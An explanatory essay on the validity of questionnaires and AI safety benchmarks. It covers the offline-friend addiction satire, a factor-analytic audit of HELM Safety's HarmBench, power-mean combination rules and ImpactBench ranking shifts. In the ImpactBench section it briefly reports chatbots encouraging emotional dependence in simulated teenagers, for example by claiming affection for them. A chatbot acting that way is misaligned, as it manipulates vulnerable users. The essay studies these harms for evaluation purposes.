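### Technology-addiction questionnaires

The psychiatrist Ivan Goldberg coined the term "Internet Addiction Disorder" in 1995 as satire, according to *The Psychologist*, the British Psychological Society's magazine. Researchers later developed serious questionnaires for addiction to the internet, Facebook and smartphones, often by rewording older ones. *Development and Validation of the Social Network Addiction Scale (SNAddS-6S)* began with 18 items about Facebook and changed "Facebook" to "Social Networks". *Validation of the Social Networking Activity Intensity Scale* made a similar change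 for Chinese school pupils. Its eight reworded items formed one factor and had good internal consistency (0.86) and retest reliability (0.84).

Satchell, Fido and colleagues (2020), in *Development of an Offline-Friend Addiction Questionnaire (O-FAQ)*, tested how much such statistics prove. They made a 37-item questionnaire by taking items from four social media questionnaires and replacing the references to social media with "spending time with friends". One item was "I become irritable if I am unable to spend time with friends". A sample of 807 people recruited through British universities rated each item from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

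The new questionnaire passed the field's usual tests. The researchers settled on three factors, which they named social rumination, life disruption and affective reactions. Factor scores were stable over four weeks, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.86. People with higher scores spent more time with friends and took more risks with their health, and those who scored high on life disruption were less conscientious.

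Satchell and colleagues then applied two published rules for deciding who is an addict. The lenient rule requires a score of at least 3 on more than half of the items, and 69% of the sample met it. The strict rule requires at least 3 on every item, and only five people (0.62%) met it. Both rules used the same answers, so the hundredfold difference comes entirely from how they combine the item scores.

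Both rules also count a 3 as a symptom, although it means "neither agree nor disagree". Someone who chose the middle option 37 times would be classified as addicted even under the strict rule.

The study was meant as satire, and its authors don't think that friend addiction exists. It shows that a questionnaire can have stable factors and plausible correlations while labelling ordinary social life as a disorder. The tests of those factors and correlations didn't compare the scores with a clinical diagnosis or any other independent evidence of harm. The study doesn't show that nobody has a harmful relationship with social media, and a few respondents may really have been neglecting their work or families to see friends.

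Another weakness is that smartphone addiction scales correlate only weakly with recorded phone use. In 2019, David Ellis and colleagues compared ten smartphone scales with Apple Screen Time data from 238 people. The correlations were generally poor, and people's simple estimates of their own use tended to do better than the addiction scales. In 2021, Douglas Parry and colleagues pooled many such studies and found that self-reported use correlated with logged use at 0.38, while scales of problematic use correlated with it at only 0.25.

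A low correlation with logged time undermines studies that treat an addiction scale as a measure of how much people use their phones. It doesn't by itself invalidate the scale, because a delivery driver may use a phone all day without having a problem. Satchell and colleagues cite Davidson, Shaw and Ellis, who found that technology scales capture aspects of mental health rather than actual use. If so, a correlation between "smartphone addiction" and depression may partly be a correlation between two measures of distress.

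A dependence axis could likewise treat ordinary warmth as unhealthy. A developer could check for this by having the judge score messages between two close friends, with one of them labelled as a chatbot. If the dependence rating is high, clinicians could say whether the chatbot label justifies it or whether the rubric would rate any affectionate relationship as harmful.

### The HELM Safety audit

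HELM Safety, a public leaderboard from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, tests language models on five datasets and averages the results into a single score. Stewart and colleagues audited the version available in June 2026 to see whether the score could be used to infer a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Four of the five datasets plausibly measure this tendency.

Three of the four datasets were saturated, meaning that almost every model passed almost every item. Their average pass rates were between 0.92 and 0.94. Saturated datasets can still reveal an unusually weak model, but they add nearly the same amount to every other model's total. An average gives each dataset the same nominal weight, but the datasets with the widest spread of scores determine most of the ranking. For example, suppose four datasets are unrelated, and three have a standard deviation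 of 0.03 across models while the fourth has one of 0.20. The fourth will account for about 94% of the variance in their average.

HarmBench was the dataset in HELM Safety that still separated the models, with an average pass rate of 0.67. Its 398 usable items were 199 direct requests, 99 requests set in a longer context and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Two AI judges scored each answer, and Stewart and colleagues counted an answer as a pass only if both gave it full marks.

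They then compared how well statistical models predicted held-out results for the 81 language models, including the one- and three-factor versions described earlier:

| Statistical model | Log-loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| One factor, basic version | 0.470 |
| One factor, best version | 0.322 |
| Two to ten factors, with no structure set in advance | 0.282 to 0.287 |
| Three factors, by type of request | 0.258 |
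| Seven factors, by subject of the harm | 0.255 |

A log-loss of 0.258 means the three-factor model gave the actual result a probability of about 77% on average (geometric mean). The best one-factor model gave it about 72%. The three-factor model did better in all five random splits of the data. A seven-factor model predicted slightly better than the three-factor model, but Stewart and colleagues preferred three factors because the gain was tiny and required estimating many more quantities. They claim only that one factor is too few, not that they have found the true number.

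The factors for direct and contextual requests correlated at 0.785. The copyright factor correlated with them at only 0.451 and 0.603. A plausible reason is that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the model memorised it. A model that hasn't memorised a song's lyrics can't reproduce them, even if it readily complies with dangerous requests.

An invented pair of models shows why this matters:

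| Items passed | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct requests (199) | 189 | 119 |
| Contextual requests (99) | 79 | 59 |
| Copyright requests (100) | 10 | 100 |
| Total (398) | 278 | 278 |

Both models would score 70%. But B fails on 120 direct and contextual requests, while A fails on only 30.

Copyright items may explain most of the evidence against a single factor. When Stewart and colleagues removed them, separating direct from contextual requests reduced the log-loss from 0.293 to 0.278, a much smaller improvement than with them included. The two-factor model still predicted better in all five splits. However, this comparison used the basic one-factor model. The best one-factor model also allows for a minimum chance of passing each item, which had made a large difference on the full dataset. The researchers chose the basic version because it differs from their two-factor model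 only in the number of factors, but the best version might have narrowed or closed the gap.

In the second part of the audit, Stewart and colleagues looked for differential item functioning, here meaning items on which equally safe models from OpenAI and Anthropic had different pass rates. The two developers' models had similar average scores on HarmBench, 0.866 and 0.889. When the researchers matched models on the total score, one test flagged 13 items and another flagged 17. When they matched models separately within each type of request, the first test flagged one item and the second flagged two.

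The total may hide different strengths, which would explain this. A model that does well on copyright and one that does well on direct requests can have the same total, so matching on the total treats them as equally safe even though they are not equally likely to pass a given item. But among other possible explanations, matching within a type uses scores on the items being tested, so it can remove some or all of a real difference between the developers.

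Some differences also remained. The counts above use a strict cut-off designed to limit false alarms across a whole set of items. With a looser cut-off for each item, the first test flagged 94 items when matching on the total and 50 when matching within types, compared with about 20 expected by chance alone. In the analysis by subject, a few flags for cybercrime remained even with the strict cut-off.

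Stewart and colleagues also caution that their 81 models are a convenience sample and that models from the same developer are not independent. The AI judges may be biased, and a different pass mark could change the results. The researchers didn't repeat the analysis with HarmBench's original scoring system, so their conclusions apply to HELM's version of HarmBench. The evidence for giving copyright its own score is good, but the evidence for scoring direct and contextual requests separately is weaker.

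They also concede that a composite can rank overall safety, and that this is sometimes enough. They object to treating a higher total as evidence that a model is safer on any particular attribute.

### How a combination rule hides harm

An average can hide one severe rating among mild ones, as in the earlier example of a chatbot that described a suicide method. On four axes rated from 1 to 10, a conversation with ratings of 1, 1, 9 and 1 has the same average as one with a 3 on every axis.

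An average is compensatory, meaning a good result on one axis can cancel out a bad result on another. With equal weights, a chatbot's average stays the same if its dependence rating falls from 7 to 1 while its self-harm rating rises from 1 to 7. A developer who trains a chatbot to improve its average may therefore reduce whichever harm is easiest to reduce and neglect the most dangerous one.

Taking the highest rating prevents this. Between the average and the highest rating lies a family of rules called power means:

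total = ((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p increases, the worst axes count for more, until the total nearly equals the highest rating.

| Axis ratings | Average (p = 1) | p = 2 | p = 4 | Highest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 9, 1 | 3 | 4.6 | 6.4 | 9 |
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 9, 9, 9, 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The worst-case rule separates the first two conversations but treats the first and third as equally harmful. It is also more vulnerable to errors by the judge. If each axis has a 5% chance of a false high rating, and the errors are independent, a conversation that is harmless on all four axes has a 19% chance of getting a high total. With 13 axes, the chance is 49%.

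Averaging across conversations can hide a severe harm that the worst-case rule identifies in a single conversation. If 999 conversations with a chatbot each have a highest rating of 1 and another has a highest rating of 9, the average is 1.008. Developers concerned about rare disasters should also report how many conversations exceeded a dangerous level on each axis.

### How ImpactBench's rankings changed

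ImpactBench's results show how weighting affects real scores. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues calculated each chatbot's pass rate in two ways. The main pass rate counts every conversation equally, so source benchmarks with more metrics have more influence. Two of the 26 sources, a Stanford taxonomy of chatbot harms and the child-safety benchmark KORA, supply 52% of the metrics for undesirable behaviour. The alternative weights every source equally, so a source with one metric for undesirable behaviour counts as much as the Stanford taxonomy, which has 109.

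The first choice lets the most prolific benchmark developers set the priorities, while the second can give six conversations as much influence as 654.

For desirable behaviour, the ten chatbots finished in the same order both ways. For avoiding undesirable behaviour, some of them changed places:

| Chatbot | Every conversation equal | Rank | Every source equal | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 68.4% | 1 | 63.3% | 1 |
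| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.3% | 2 | 58.5% | 4 |
| Grok 4.6 | 64.3% | 3 | 58.6% | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.6% | 4 | 59.3% | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.8% | 5 | 55.9% | 5 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 50.5% | 6 | 47.1% | 7 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 49.9% | 7 | 48.0% | 6 |

The bottom three models kept their places, and the two rankings are similar overall, with a rank correlation of 0.94. Under equal source weights, less than a point separates second place from fourth. It is reasonable to conclude that Terra did better than DeepSeek V4 Flash, which came last in both rankings, but not that Luna is safer than Sonnet.

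Terra led Luna by only 0.2 points on desirable behaviour, and removing either KORA or the Stanford taxonomy put Luna ahead. On avoiding undesirable behaviour, Terra still led no matter which single source was removed.

Rankings on single sources could differ much more. GLM-5.2 was ninth of ten for desirable behaviour overall but first on a measure of support for creativity. The ranking for desirable behaviour on financial advice was roughly the reverse of the ranking on everything else (correlation −0.57). Sonnet was fourth on undesirable behaviour overall but best at avoiding behaviour that encourages emotional dependence. Someone choosing a chatbot for a lonely relative would learn more from that result than from the overall score.

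Archiwaranguprok and colleagues reported in the abstract of an earlier version that rankings also shifted between teenage and adult contexts. In the October version, each chatbot's relative strengths were fairly consistent across the two contexts. The median correlation between a chatbot's teenage and adult results on the various sources was 0.81 for desirable behaviour and 0.86 for avoiding undesirable behaviour. These correlations compare each chatbot only with itself, so they don't show how often two chatbots changed places in the rankings.

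The age averages also obscure differences in opposite directions. Chatbots avoided undesirable behaviour 2.7 percentage points more often with simulated teenagers than with adults. But they were 20 points less likely to give teenagers emotional support without also encouraging dependence, for example by claiming to feel affection for them. This result is worrying because teenagers use chatbots, but it is tentative. With three scenarios per age group and ten chatbots, 20 points is a difference of six conversations out of 30.

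ImpactBench's main safeguard is letting readers trace a total back to its parts. Its website gives each chatbot an "AI Nutrition Label" with letter grades for categories such as avoiding sycophancy and promoting learning. Readers can open a grade to see the metrics, scenarios and judge's decisions behind it. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues recommend interpreting the results mainly at the level of metrics and sources.

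This makes errors easier to find. For example, all ten chatbots failed every test of undesirable behaviour drawn from a source about AI intruding on users' planning. The researchers say someone needs to audit the rubric and the judgments before blaming the chatbots. Like a saturated dataset, a test that every chatbot fails doesn't help rank them, but it lowers all their totals.

The label still has an overall grade, which can mislead. Luna gets a B− for a score of 0.71, and Sonnet gets a C+ for 0.69. These scores match the pass rates over all the metrics, so they combine missed benefits with harms. A reader who looks only at the letters might think the two models differ meaningfully in safety when they hardly differ. Readers can discover this because the grade is traceable, but traceability doesn't justify the weights or show that the total predicts anything.

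### When a composite is still useful

A formative index such as the Apgar score can be useful without a single construct behind it, and none of these cases proves otherwise. A safety team with thousands of conversations to review has to decide where to start, and a regulator may need one figure to track over time. If the axes aren't combined, whoever makes the decision will still weigh them informally.

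A total score needs a stated purpose, because different uses require different kinds of accuracy. A total that sorts conversations for review should seldom miss a dangerous one, even if it raises many false alarms. A total for comparing chatbots needs to be equally accurate for each of them. SAD PERSONS began as a teaching aid, and its usefulness for teaching was not evidence that clinicians could use it to decide who should go home from hospital.

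The weights also need a justification, such as the judgments of clinicians and users about severity, or data on how much damage each harm does. A developer may not need exact weights. Suppose that in every 1,000 conversations, chatbot A enables self-harm twice and encourages dependence 50 times, while B does so 4 and 40 times. If one case of enabling self-harm counts as much as w cases of dependence, the totals are:

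A = 2w + 50

B = 4w + 40

B looks safer if w is below 5, and A if it is above 5. The developer therefore only needs to argue that enabling self-harm is more than five times as bad as encouraging dependence, which few people would dispute.

Sometimes the choice of weights doesn't affect how two models rank. On ImpactBench, Terra had higher pass rates than Gemini 3.7 Flash for both desirable and undesirable behaviour in all three domains, so any positive weights for those six scores would put Terra ahead of Gemini. Sonnet beat Terra on only one of the six, avoiding undesirable social behaviour, and by just 0.6 points. Sonnet could rank first only if that score received almost all the weight.

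Even when a formative index has good weights, its developers still need to show that its parts cover the harms named in its purpose, that the judge rates each part reliably, and that the parts still distinguish between chatbots. They should repeat the last check as chatbots improve, because chatbots can all end up with nearly the same score on a part that once separated them. They should also publish the axis scores beside the total and test whether reasonable changes to the weights alter the decision.

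If the developer claims that the total score predicts harm to real users, the score should also predict their outcomes better than a simpler measure, such as users' own answers to a question about how they are doing.
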